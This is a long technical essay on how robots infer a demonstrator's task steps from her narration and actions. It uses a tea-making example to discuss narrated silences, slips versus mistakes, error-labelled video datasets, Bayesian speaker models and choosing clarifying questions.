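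A change in detail partway through a task causes trouble for alignment methods that treat remarks as a simple sequence. Suppose the kettle's lid sticks, and the tea-maker adds a third remark:

| Second | Remark | What she means it to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "getting a cup" | Getting the cup onto the counter |
| 10 | "now the water" | Everything from picking up the kettle to switching it on |
| 17 | "twist it" | Two or three seconds of work on the lid |

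All three remarks are true, but "twist it" describes a small part of the step that "now the water" describes, and Sharma and colleagues' alignment rule doesn't allow a return to an earlier description. If each label starts with its remark and runs until the next one, "twist it" will cover the last 35 seconds of the recording, including filling the kettle, wiping the counter and switching the kettle on.

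A method that allowed steps inside steps could avoid this, but it would have to work out the level of each remark. The words alone often don't show it, since "now the lid" sounds like "now the water". Counting remarks doesn't help either, because the tea-maker with the stuck lid said more than she would have if it had opened easily, although her plan was the same.

### What silence would teach a robot about tea

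In the original recording, the tea-maker says nothing after "now the water" at second 10. A learner that assumes she announces every subgoal will choose the two-goal decomposition. It would make the same choice if she had planned to clean the counter as a separate step, or if she had gathered the cup and kettle first and happened to speak early. The table lists the boundaries it could miss.

| Second | What she starts doing | What the learner concludes from her silence | Why she might not mention a new step |
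|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Filling the kettle | This continues the step that began when she picked up the kettle | "Now the water" seems to cover it already |
| 40 | Wiping the counter | Wiping is part of dealing with the water | Anyone watching can see the spill |
| 50 | Switching the kettle on | This belongs to the same step as filling it | She does it every day without thinking |

If wiping was a separate step, the mistake leaves the robot without a label for it, so nobody can ask the robot to do that step alone, and a controller trained on the labels can never choose it.

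More recordings wouldn't necessarily correct the error. If she wipes the counter in 20 recordings and never mentions it, a learner that counts each silence as separate evidence will put the probability that wiping was ever a subgoal close to zero. But if she is silent because the wiping is obvious, that reason applies to all 20 recordings, and the last 19 add very little evidence.

### Filling the gaps

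Researchers can ask about every action, as they did for HD-EPIC, and a tea-maker would then mention the wiping. But she would also mention the tap, the lid and the cupboard door, so the learner would have too many possible steps instead of too few, and little evidence of which ones she had treated as goals. Asking about every action is also slow. And if people adopt suggested purposes more easily when they are thinking about details, a question such as "Was that to keep the counter clean?" is especially risky after an hour of naming small movements.

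Structured interviews let researchers ask directly about goals and decisions, and the cricothyrotomy study shows that they bring out steps experts don't mention unprompted. But Sullivan and colleagues estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture an hour of an expert's knowledge. A robotics team could save time by interviewing each demonstrator once per task instead of once per recording, but the answers would describe her habits and might not apply to the day she spilled the water.

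*Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* describes an approach that takes less work, tested on a procedure for placing a tube in a large vein in the neck. The researchers made a first list from published instructions and one interview that included a simulated procedure, then surveyed 13 people. The survey added no procedural steps but supplied most of the 39 decision points. Three experts then checked the list while performing the procedure on a simulator. One careful interview may be enough to list the actions in a well-documented procedure, but identifying the decisions requires more people.

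Using several demonstrators also helps when each forgets different things. In *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis of training studies, all seven articles that described their interviews used more than one expert. The researchers then reached agreement through discussion or repeated rounds of review. Merging accounts this way makes sense for a training course, which needs one good procedure, but is less suitable for finding out what one person intended. If one tea-maker plans to wipe the counter and another plans to gather everything first, a merged list will contain both steps, even though neither planned both. A learner could safely use the list as a set of possible steps, as long as it doesn't assume that every demonstrator followed all of them.

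The easiest remedy is to conclude nothing from a narrator's silence. Damen and colleagues do this when they test action recognition, by scoring only the actions that someone narrated. A system is then not penalized for detecting a closing door that nobody mentioned. But the test provides little evidence of how well the system recognizes the actions people tend to leave out.

For the tea recording, a learner that ignored silence would still consider both the two-goal and the clean-counter decompositions possible. The remark at second 10 would still count against gathering first, because she said it aloud. Ignoring silence avoids a false conclusion but can waste evidence. If she nearly always announces her steps, and has said "now the counter" on other days, her silence at second 40 suggests that this time she was only mopping up. To use that evidence, the learner would need to estimate how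 often she leaves such a step unannounced.

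## When the words and the actions disagree

Demonstrators leave things out, and they also say one thing and do another. If the tea-maker says "now the sugar" but spoons sweetener into her cup, a robot that learns by pairing the remark with the movement may fetch sweetener whenever someone asks for sugar. The right correction depends on why her words and actions differ, and there are at least six possible explanations.

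| Explanation | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She meant to pick up the sugar but took the jar beside it | The movement |
| Change of plan | After speaking, she saw that the sugar had run out and chose sweetener | Nothing, but the remark is out of date |
| Wrong belief | She thinks the jar contains sugar | Her belief |
| Misnaming | She wanted sweetener but said "sugar" | The word |
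| Reason made up afterwards | She took the wrong jar, and later says she is cutting down on sugar | The movement, and then the explanation |
| Speech shaped for the listener | She wanted sweetener but said "sugar" because the robot doesn't know the other word | Nothing, from her point of view |

There are real cases of all six. The psychologist Donald Norman collected slips, including one by a person who meant to put the lid back on a sugar bowl but put it on a coffee cup. His collection also has a good example of misnaming. Someone who had recently been playing cards was copying pages correctly at a photocopier, but counted them aloud from "ten" to "jack, queen, king".

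Earlier sections described the other four. The cook who switched from a brush to the rough side of a sponge changed plan partway through. The doctor who wrongly decided that a hip was dislocated had a false belief. People in the choice blindness experiment gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. The tutor who shook an object and said "here!" did both for the robot's benefit, since neither helped get the object into the container.

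Two descriptions can also differ without conflicting. In *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of videos of industrial work, participants labeled the same action "hold metal bar" and "assist coworker", which can both be true. Agreement on small actions was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it rose to 0.54 when the researchers grouped similar words. Agreement on larger steps was 0.97. A learner that treated every difference in wording as a conflict would find too many conflicts.

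### The shopping list and the detective

In *Intention*, the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the modern name for this difference, *direction of fit*. The man's purchases are supposed to fit his list, while the detective's list is supposed to fit the purchases.

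When the tea-maker says "now the sugar" to announce what she is about to do, her remark works like the man's list. If she adds sweetener by accident, the mistake is in her action, and changing the label to "sweetener" would hide the mistake. Anscombe describes a similar case in which someone says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B.

A third-party label works like the detective's record. If an annotator writes "adds sugar" and the jar held sweetener, the annotator should correct the label. Such labels are still often good evidence of intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* notes her observation that when we describe what someone is doing, we usually list things they are doing intentionally. Annotators are therefore likely to be right about most ordinary actions, and most likely to be wrong when an action doesn't go as the demonstrator intended.

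Live narration can include records and predictions as well as lists. "Oh, I've spilled some" reports what has happened, and "I'm going to drip on the counter" is probably a prediction. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe distinguishes intentions from predictions by whether the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. It applies to "I'm going to wipe the counter" but not to the dripping. Replay narration usually works like a record, even though the speaker is the person who acted, because she is describing a video that she can no longer change.

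A recipe or a coach's standard adds another list to compare with the demonstrator's words and actions. In one of Grauman and colleagues' videos, a coach can find a mistake even when the player did exactly what she meant to do.

Anscombe also allows two exceptions to the claim about where the mistake lies. If the man changed his mind in the shop, nobody has made a mistake. If his list included something he couldn't buy there, such as shark-fishing tackle in Oxford, he made an error of judgment rather than a mistake in shopping. These exceptions match the change of plan and the wrong belief in the table. A learner therefore can't conclude from a mismatch alone that the demonstrator made a mistake in carrying out the task.

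One objection is that people can be wrong about their own aims. The tea-maker may sincerely say that she wipes the counter for hygiene when she is really putting off some other job. If she can be wrong about this, it seems odd to count her movements as mistakes when they don't match her words.

If the man's purchases don't match his shopping list, the mistake is in the purchases, because he uses the list to decide what to buy. A demonstrator's remark has the same status only if it states the plan that is guiding her action. When she explains her motives, she is reporting on herself, and her report can be false in the same way as the detective's record of what the man buys.

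This reply works, but a researcher first has to decide whether a remark was guiding the action, and the remark alone is often not enough to tell.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The usual terms come from Norman's 1981 work on slips and James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*. A *slip* is a failure to carry out a plan correctly, and a *lapse* is a failure of memory while carrying it out. In a *mistake*, the person carries out the plan, but the plan is wrong. For a study published in 1979, Reason had 35 people keep diaries of their slips for two weeks, and they recorded 433. One person started to pour a second kettle of boiling water into a pot of tea, forgetting that they had just made it.

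Comparing words with actions can reveal slips, but it often misses mistakes in Reason's sense. If the tea-maker believes the sweetener is sugar, she says "sugar" and reaches for the jar she meant to. She notices nothing wrong, and only someone who knows what is in the jar can see the problem.

Smooth movement isn't good evidence of intention either. In what Norman calls a *capture* slip, a familiar routine takes over from the intended one. Someone who goes to the bedroom to change for dinner may end up in bed. Each movement is fluent and the sequence makes sense, so an algorithm that looks for recurring patterns would find a step the person never meant to take.

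### What error datasets record

Several video collections label errors, but they mostly define an error as a departure from a procedure rather than from the performer's plan.

*CaptainCook4D* (Peddi, Arya and colleagues, 2023) contains 384 recordings of eight people cooking 24 recipes. Of these, 173 follow the recipe and 211 contain errors. For the error recordings, participants could make up errors as they cooked, follow a prepared script with missing or reordered steps, or write their own script. They also made many errors by accident. In one recording of cucumber raita, the cook made three errors on purpose and forgot to peel the cucumber.

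A cook who skips a step because her script leaves it out has done what she planned. In Anscombe's terms, the script is her shopping list, and the basket matches it. Yet the category "missing step" covers both her and the cook who forgot the peeling. Peddi and colleagues say that the collection has both intentional and unintentional errors, but their counts of recordings don't separate the two. For scripted recordings, a researcher could separate them by checking each error against the script, but improvised errors have no script to check.

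In *HoloAssist* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), one person does a task, such as assembling furniture, while another watches through a headset camera and gives spoken advice. About 6% of the short actions are mistakes. Performers were not asked to make mistakes, and Peddi and colleagues class them all as unintentional. Annotators recorded whether the performer corrected each mistake, the instructor corrected it aloud, or nobody did. These labels are useful evidence about intention, but Wang and colleagues merged the three groups into one for their benchmark.

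*Assembly101* (Sener, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) recorded 53 adults taking apart and putting together toy vehicles, with a picture of the finished toy but no instructions. Of about 60,000 assembly segments, 15.9% are mistakes and 6.7% are corrections. These totals appear to count each action once for each of 12 cameras, so there are probably about 800 separate mistakes and 340 corrections.

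| Dataset | Errors | Does it separate intended from unintended errors? |
|---|---|---|
| CaptainCook4D | 211 of 384 recordings | No, although it contains both |
| HoloAssist | About 6% of short actions | No, but nobody asked for errors |
| Assembly101 | 15.9% of assembly segments | No, but nobody asked for errors |

The performer may have intended an action even when nobody planned the error. In one Assembly101 example, a builder attaches a toy's cabin before its interior, which then won't fit. The builder presumably meant to attach the cabin but wrongly expected the interior to fit afterwards. "Attaching the cabin" would accurately describe both the plan and the movement.

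Some labeled errors may not be errors. Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, had annotators review 25 videos from each of four collections. The annotators judged that 74% of the labeled errors in CaptainCook4D were real mistakes, compared with 65% in Assembly101, 72% in EgoOops and 51% in EgoPER. They counted the rest as acceptable variations. They judged each error by whether it would affect the result or a later step, so their judgments don't show what the performers intended.

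More detailed categories don't solve this. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) separates procedural errors, such as leaving out a step, from execution errors, such as using the wrong technique. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) distinguishes doing steps in the wrong order from doing a step incorrectly, such as cutting something into two pieces when the instructions call for three. Either kind can be deliberate or accidental. The list that Saran and colleagues used for robot teaching even counts both accidental drops and deliberate changes of strategy as errors.

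### How hindsight labels hide a failed attempt

Hindsight labels remove the conflict by changing the words to fit the result. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this in 2017, called hindsight experience replay, for robots that learn by trial and error. Suppose a robot tries to push a block to position g, but the block stops at g′. If the reward R is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, then:

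R(result g′, goal g) = 0

R(result g′, goal g′) = 1

An attempt that misses its goal g but reaches g′ is a successful example of how to reach g′, so the robot can learn from it. Hindsight relabeling also keeps a copy of the attempt with its original goal. Human demonstrations labeled in hindsight usually have no record of the original goal.

In the tea recording, the tea-maker spills some water while carrying the kettle back. "Carry the kettle back and drip water on the counter" is a correct hindsight label. It may train the executor better than "carry the kettle back", which would teach a robot that dripping is part of carrying a kettle. But it is worse for the controller, which learns what to do next. After enough such labels, the controller could learn that dripping water is a normal step between filling a kettle and wiping up.

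The label also hides why she wiped the counter. If wetting the counter was one step and drying it another, the wiping no longer looks like a repair. Keeping one label for what she was trying to do and another for what happened would avoid this. Loginova and Keller do something similar when they add artificial errors to videos. In one example, a person spills while making a latte, then cleans up and pours again, and the data connect the correction to the error that caused it.

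Young children seem to recognize a failed attempt as a failure and infer what the person was trying to do. In a 1995 experiment, Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something, such as pull apart a toy dumbbell. The children then did what the adult had been trying to do about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed.

### Tests that separate the explanations

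The six explanations predict different behavior before and after the mismatch. The table shows what the tea-maker might do if someone pointed out the sweetener.

| Explanation | Where she probably looked before reaching | What she probably does when someone points it out |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | At the sugar | Starts again with sugar |
| Change of plan | At the sugar, then at the sweetener | Keeps the tea and says that she changed her mind |
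| Wrong belief | At the sweetener | Is surprised, and starts again with sugar |
| Misnaming | At the sweetener | Keeps the tea and corrects the word |
| Reason made up afterwards | At the sugar, if it began as a slip | Keeps the tea and defends the choice |
| Speech shaped for the listener | At the sweetener | Keeps the tea and explains why she used that word |

Correction is the easiest of these signs to observe. By changing either the tea or the word, she shows which one didn't match what she wanted. But people leave many errors uncorrected. Assembly101 has fewer than half as many corrections as mistakes, although one correction can fix several mistakes. In a study of speech published in 1983, Willem Levelt asked people to describe patterns of colored dots, and they corrected just under half of their wrong color names.

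An exclamation can help even when no correction follows. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello reported in 1998 that infants aged 14 to 18 months copied almost twice as many actions that an adult marked with "There!" as with "Woops!". A robot could use the same cue. *IndEgo* asked some of its participants to say when they had made a mistake. Exclamations and self-reports only reveal errors that people notice.

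Interruptions can show which goal is still active. In experiments that Maria Ovsiankina published in 1928, people tended to return to an interrupted task unprompted. If someone called the tea-maker away during the wiping and she came back and switched on the kettle, a dry counter was probably not very important to her, though she might also have forgotten it. Botvinick and Bylsma found in 2005 that interrupting people who were making coffee caused slips, so the test can produce the kind of error it is meant to detect.

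Changing the scene can show whether an action serves a goal or is a habit. In a 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. The rats pressed less, which suggests they had pressed to get the food. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing. The equivalent test for the tea-maker is to give her a dry counter. If she wipes it anyway, the wiping could be either a planned step or a habit.

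A slip and a wrong belief lead to the same correction, but gaze could help tell them apart. Spiers and Maguire used gaze to check what taxi drivers said they had looked at, and *Mistake Attribution* (2025) describes an earlier system that detects mistakes by comparing a person's gaze with the expected gaze. But in HoloAssist, a model that used video, hand positions and gaze found only 50% of the mistakes, compared with 46% for random guessing. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only 26 mistakes, so the result is weak evidence either way.

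The most direct test is to give people a plan and see whether someone else can recover it from their narration. ALFRED comes close, but a model can find most of the planner's steps without any words, which leaves little room to show what words add. Researchers could set a harder test by asking cooks to narrate while following CaptainCook4D's scripts, then having listeners judge which missing steps were deliberate. A cook might mention that her script leaves out the peeling, but she couldn't mention it if she had simply forgotten that step.

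## Inferring the plan from words and actions together

A learner can treat the demonstrator's words and movements as two kinds of evidence about her plan. It lists the plans she might have had, then works out how likely each one was to produce both what she did and what she said. This lets the learner use her remarks, which offer some of the best hints about the plan, without trusting every one and copying her mistakes.

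### The formula

In the notation used earlier, z is the plan, ξ is the recorded behavior and u is the narration. Bayes' rule gives:

P(z | ξ, u) ∝ P(z) × P(ξ | z) × P(u | z, ξ)

The learner multiplies the three numbers on the right for each plan, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

P(z) is the probability of the plan before anyone looks at this recording. It could come from how other people make tea, or from what this person did on other days.

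P(ξ | z) is the probability that someone with this plan would move this way. It has to leave room for slips, because otherwise one wrong movement would rule out the true plan. A common choice makes each action less likely the more it costs:

P(action | situation, z) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

The cost of an action is what it would take to finish the plan starting with that action. If β is zero, the person acts at random, and if β is large, she almost always chooses the action with the lowest cost. This model accounts well for small detours but poorly for capture slips, in which a familiar routine takes over, because these can include a whole series of fluent movements in the wrong direction.

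P(u | z, ξ) is the *speaker model*, which describes how someone with plan z would talk while making the movements ξ. It accounts for silences as well as remarks, so it has to represent how often she leaves a step unmentioned, how early or late she speaks, and how much of the task one remark covers. It depends on ξ because people also talk about things they didn't plan. For example, the tea-maker says "twist it" only if the lid sticks.

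In the gather-first plan, the nearest boundary comes six seconds after she says "now the water". Her remark fits this plan fairly well if she often speaks that early, but counts heavily against it if she rarely does.

Sharma and colleagues' training method has no factor for what the speaker left out, because it takes the list of descriptions as complete.

### One remark, one silence and one contrary movement

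Suppose only the two-goal and clean-counter plans are left, so the learner has to decide whether the wiping was a repair or a step of its own. Three pieces of evidence bear on the choice:

- At second 10 she says "now the water". Both plans have a step that starts there, but the words fit slightly better if she is thinking about boiling water than if she is thinking about filling a kettle.
- At second 40 she starts wiping and says nothing. This is an unannounced step in the clean-counter plan. In the two-goal plan there is no step to announce, though she might still have mentioned the spill.
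- She wipes the counter before switching the kettle on. This goes against the two-goal plan, because someone who mainly wants boiling water would usually switch the kettle on first and wipe while it heats.

The table gives invented probabilities for each. A full narrator announces 95% of her steps, and a selective one announces 40%.

| | Two-goal plan | Clean-counter plan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the recording | 0.5 | 0.5 |
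| Wipes before switching the kettle on | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chooses the words "now the water" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Says nothing at second 40, if a full narrator | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Says nothing at second 40, if a selective narrator | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The movement has a probability of 0.9 under the clean-counter plan, which allows for a slip such as flicking the switch out of habit. The example ignores her silence at second 50, since few people would announce flicking a switch.

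For a full narrator, the two-goal plan scores 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0675, and the clean-counter plan scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.009. The probability of the two-goal plan is 0.0675 ÷ 0.0765, or 88%. For a selective narrator, the clean-counter plan scores 0.108, and the probability of the two-goal plan drops to 38%.

| Evidence used | Probability of the two-goal plan |
|---|---|
| Movement | 25% |
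| Movement and remark | 29% |
| Movement, remark and silence, if a selective narrator | 38% |
| Movement, remark and silence, if a full narrator | 88% |

The last two rows use the same recording and differ only in the assumption about how she talks. With these numbers, the two-goal plan is more likely than the clean-counter plan if she announces more than 62.5% of her steps. None of the surgeons who narrated a colonoscopy mentioned that large a share, so if she talks as they did, the clean-counter plan is still more likely.

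### Inferring a goal from an instruction

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to a maze game. A person and a robot work together to reach one of four colored gems, often behind locked doors that need a key of the same color. The person gives one instruction at the start, and an observer has to work out which gem the team wants.

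For each gem, a program computes the most efficient plan for the two players. It picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door, and uses the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely the instruction is as a description of them. If a plan contains any such actions, the program assumes nearly full narration, with a 95% chance that the person says something and an instruction that covers all of those actions.

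In one maze, the person can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is nearest the red door. When the person says "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", the model rates the yellow and blue gems as the more likely goals before anyone has moved, because a person who wanted the green or red gem would have had less reason to ask for that door.

| Average probability given to the correct gem | With the instruction | Without it |
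|---|---|---|
| Before any movement | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Halfway through | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| At the last check | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The model's guesses also closely matched those of 120 people who watched the same games, with a correlation of 0.965 when they had the instruction. The last row matters most for learning from demonstration, because the learner usually has the whole recording, and by that point the words added almost nothing about the goal. In the tea recording too, she clearly wants hot water. How she divided the job is uncertain, and Ying and colleagues' model can't estimate that because it infers a whole goal and assigns only one plan to each goal.

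Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, gave the speaker more freedom. In their model, she speaks with a fixed probability at each moment and mentions a random selection of her planned actions, up to three in the maze game and four in a simulated home. If she asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, the robot can infer that she left one out and fetch both.

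| Average probability given to the correct goal | Maze game | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| From actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| From instructions alone | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| From both | 0.74 | 0.63 |

People who saw the maze problems gave the correct goal a probability of 0.67 on average. Combining evidence from words and actions clearly helps here, but it would probably help less in ordinary conversation, because the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous or incomplete. The speaker model has not been tested on people talking freely while their hands are busy.

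The two models also treat silence differently. In the 2023 model, a person who says nothing probably doesn't need help. In the 2024 model, the chance of speaking is the same for every goal, so silence gives no evidence about which goal the person has. In the tea example, ignoring the silence would leave the two-goal plan at 29%.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer a whole goal together with a joint policy, which specifies what the person and the robot should each do in any situation. The policy has no named steps or boundaries, so it can't show whether someone thinks of fetching the plates and forks as one job or two.

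### Inferring what someone cares about

A plan's purpose can also be expressed as a *reward function*, which scores each situation or action by how much the person wants it. Several methods use language to learn one.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had a learner steer a robot around a screen to collect colored shapes. A teacher who knew what each shape was worth sent chat messages after every round. A literal version of the artificial learner used only what the messages mentioned. A "pragmatic" version also lowered its estimate for every feature the teacher left out, and treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise. With live teachers, the pragmatic version earned 42.8% of the possible score and the literal version earned 34.7%. Human learners earned 44.3%.

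This is some evidence that omissions are informative, though the experiment can't separate the effect of omissions from the effect of treating bare mentions as praise. The teachers also had unlimited time to write and only a few colors and shapes to describe, whereas someone carrying a full kettle might leave things out because they are busy. The task also had no steps for the learner to infer, only the values of colors and shapes.

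In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. They could give an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of a feature such as spots. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions to those who would visit several. A listener can therefore use the choice between instruction and description to infer how far ahead the guide was thinking.

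The researchers scored listeners by how well tourists would do in later patches. A literal listener scored 0.79. Two listeners that assumed every guide was thinking equally far ahead scored 0.83 and 0.91, and one that used each message to infer how far ahead the guide was thinking scored 0.94. This was slightly better than a listener given the number of patches the tourist would visit (0.93), because the guides didn't follow the theory exactly. Again, the result is a reward function for the whole task.

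A learner could infer the tea-maker's narration style in the same way. Suppose it starts with even odds that she is a full or a selective narrator. Both plans have steps beginning at seconds 1 and 10, and she announced both steps. A full narrator does this 90% of the time and a selective narrator 16%. Adding up the four combinations of plan and style gives the two-goal plan a probability of 74%. However, two remarks are little evidence of how someone talks, and other recordings of her would be a better guide.

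*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations and language to clarify each other. IRL stands for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behavior. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The instruction "Stay away" leaves out what to avoid, and a curved path could have several explanations. A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one between the same points, then rewrites the instruction as, for example, "Stay away from the laptop."

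A language model also marks which of 19 measurements of the scene matter for the instruction. Changing the others shouldn't change the reward, so the training penalizes reward functions that respond to them. With clear instructions, this method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that simply gave the instruction to the network. For ambiguous instructions, the rewritten versions included the correct one 76.4% of the time.

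This approach uses both sources but doesn't track uncertainty. The language model generated an average of only 1.12 interpretations per instruction, and the reward function was then trained on them as if they were correct. Comparison with a shortest path would also be of limited use in the kitchen, because wiping is a detour from the quickest way to boil water whether she planned it or not. Hwang and colleagues infer a reward function rather than a sequence of steps.

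### Methods that represent steps

Some methods infer something closer to a task decomposition. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that infers small programs, including the subgoals and their order, from demonstrations. It judges each program by whether a planner with limited abilities would have produced the recorded behavior. This is one way to calculate P(ξ | z) when z is a sequence of steps.

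*L\*LM* (2024) combines demonstrations, labeled examples and natural language to learn a *finite automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. An automaton can express a rule such as "after a spill, wipe the counter before switching the kettle on". This kind of condition separates the two tea plans, but a goal such as "hot water" omits it. An automaton that correctly describes the task may still divide it differently than a particular demonstrator does.

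Representing the steps of a plan greatly increases the number of possible explanations for what someone does. Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Plan Recognition*, studied students using a virtual chemistry lab. A student who mixes substances A and B may be testing four substances in pairs or about to mix all four in one flask. Each candidate plan is a tree in which large steps divide into smaller ones, and a student may be following several plans at once. Seven observed actions had more than 11,000 possible explanations on average. The researchers reduce this number by asking the student about their plan.

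### Choosing a question

A useful question is one whose answer is likely to rule out a lot. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, here in bits:

H(z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

The *expected information gain* of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after hearing the answer a:

Gain(q) = H(z) − Σₐ P(a | q) × H(z | a, q)

Suppose the learner gives the two-goal and clean-counter plans a probability of 0.4 each and the gather-first plan 0.2. The entropy is 1.52 bits. It could ask about a boundary: "Did you start a new step when you picked up the kettle?" She would say yes under the first two plans and no under the third. A yes has a probability of 0.8 and leaves two equally likely plans, with an entropy of 1 bit. A no leaves only the third plan, with an entropy of 0. The expected gain is 1.52 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 bits.

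It could instead ask what the wiping was for. If she says she was only clearing up a spill, the two-goal plan is right. If she says it was part of the job, the other two plans remain, with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓ and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The gain is 1.52 − 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.97 bits, so this is the better question.

These calculations assume that people answer accurately. "Was a dry counter one of your goals?" concerns the same purpose but invites her to agree. If half of the people with the two-goal plan would say yes, the information gain falls to 0.32 bits, less than half that of the boundary question. A learner that ignores how people respond to suggestions would wrongly rate the two purpose questions as equally good.

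Mirsky and colleagues ask whether a student is following a candidate plan. If the answer is no, they remove every explanation that includes that plan or a more detailed version of it. If the answer is yes, they keep every explanation that could still develop into that plan, since the student may not have worked out the details yet. Using information gain to choose which plan to ask about took significantly fewer questions than the alternatives they tested. This is one of the few methods that infer a hierarchy of steps. However, one mistaken answer can permanently remove the true plan, whereas a method that used probabilities could recover from the mistake.

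A question also interrupts the work. For a robot that helps with cooking, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, set a cost for interrupting that is highest just after a question and then falls. The robot asks when:

H(g) > cost × log(number of likely goals)

Here g is the goal, such as a particular pasta dish. Once the robot decides to ask, it picks the question with the largest expected gain. It decides when to ask based only on how uncertain it is, so it could interrupt someone even if none of its questions would help much.

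Ghose and colleagues tested this in 967 simulated cooking sessions, each starting with a preference such as "sweet" or "breakfast".

| Information used | Moments when the top guess was right | Unhelpful robot actions per session |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| Language only, with an earlier method | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| Actions and stated preferences | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| Actions, preferences and answers to questions | 75.2–78.9% | 3.1–4.1 |

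Combining actions with language prevented many unhelpful actions but barely improved the robot's best guess. Asking roughly two questions per session improved that guess a lot. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, though, so answers from real people would probably help less.

The three trials with a real robot also couldn't show what happens when words and actions disagree, because the participants said each action aloud and software used their words as the record of what they had done. In all these tests, the robot inferred a whole recipe, not how the cook divided it.

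A robot can also learn from what the person does next. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot chooses its own actions so that the person's next action will reveal as much as possible about her goal. A kitchen robot could mop up the spill itself, then watch whether the tea-maker still reaches for the cloth. This method avoids leading questions but works only while the task is under way. The paper proposes combining it with language in future work, with speech giving the broad goal and actions filling in the details.

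### When the speaker model is wrong

All these results depend on assumptions about how people talk. Ying and colleagues chose their 95% figure by hand and decided which actions were worth mentioning. They note that real speakers may forget to mention an important action or describe a plan that isn't the most efficient. Even standing idle for a few moments could distort their model's inferences.

Extra recordings can make a wrong assumption about narration more harmful by making the learner more confident in a wrong conclusion. If the learner treats five identical tea recordings as separate evidence about one lasting plan, assuming full narration raises the probability of the two-goal plan above 99.99%, while assuming selective narration lowers it to 9%.

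A simple model of the person is sometimes safer than a sophisticated one. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared a literal robot, which assumes that a person is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that she is choosing her actions to teach it. They proved that a literal robot paired with a person who is teaching does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a person who isn't. This follows because, by definition, a literal robot does at least as well with teaching as with ordinary behavior, and no robot does better with ordinary behavior than a literal one.

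Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference could be chance. They also found that predicting people's actions more accurately doesn't always lead to better inferences about what those people want.

In the mushroom experiment, by contrast, even the listeners with a fixed assumption about the guide did better than the literal one, but the literal listener was easy to beat because it learned nothing general from an instruction to pick a particular mushroom. Both studies show that assuming one kind of speaker is risky. A practical precaution is to repeat the calculation with several plausible speaker models. If the answer moves from 38% to 88%, as it does for the tea, the recording isn't enough to settle the question.

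Researchers could also build a better speaker model by privately teaching operators different plans, then measuring how often and how early they announce each step. However, people may talk differently about plans of their own.

Even a good speaker model can fail when the words and the actions share a cause that the formula leaves out. For example, the tea-maker might mistake a reflection for a puddle, say "I'll dry this" and wipe a dry counter. Both her words and her movements come from one false belief, and she would have skipped the wiping if she had seen the counter clearly. But because they agree, the learner becomes more confident that wiping a dry counter is part of her plan.

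The learner can allow for this by considering what she might have believed, b, along with what she planned:

P(z | ξ, u) ∝ Σ_b P(z, b) × P(ξ | z, b) × P(u | z, b, ξ)

This adds many more combinations to check, and the learner can suspect a mistake only if it has its own evidence about the counter. The learner can be wrong about the world too. A robot that also mistook the reflection for a puddle would not notice the demonstrator's mistake. *Language and Experience* (2025) points out that earlier systems for inferring goals from words and actions assume that the effects of every action are already known.
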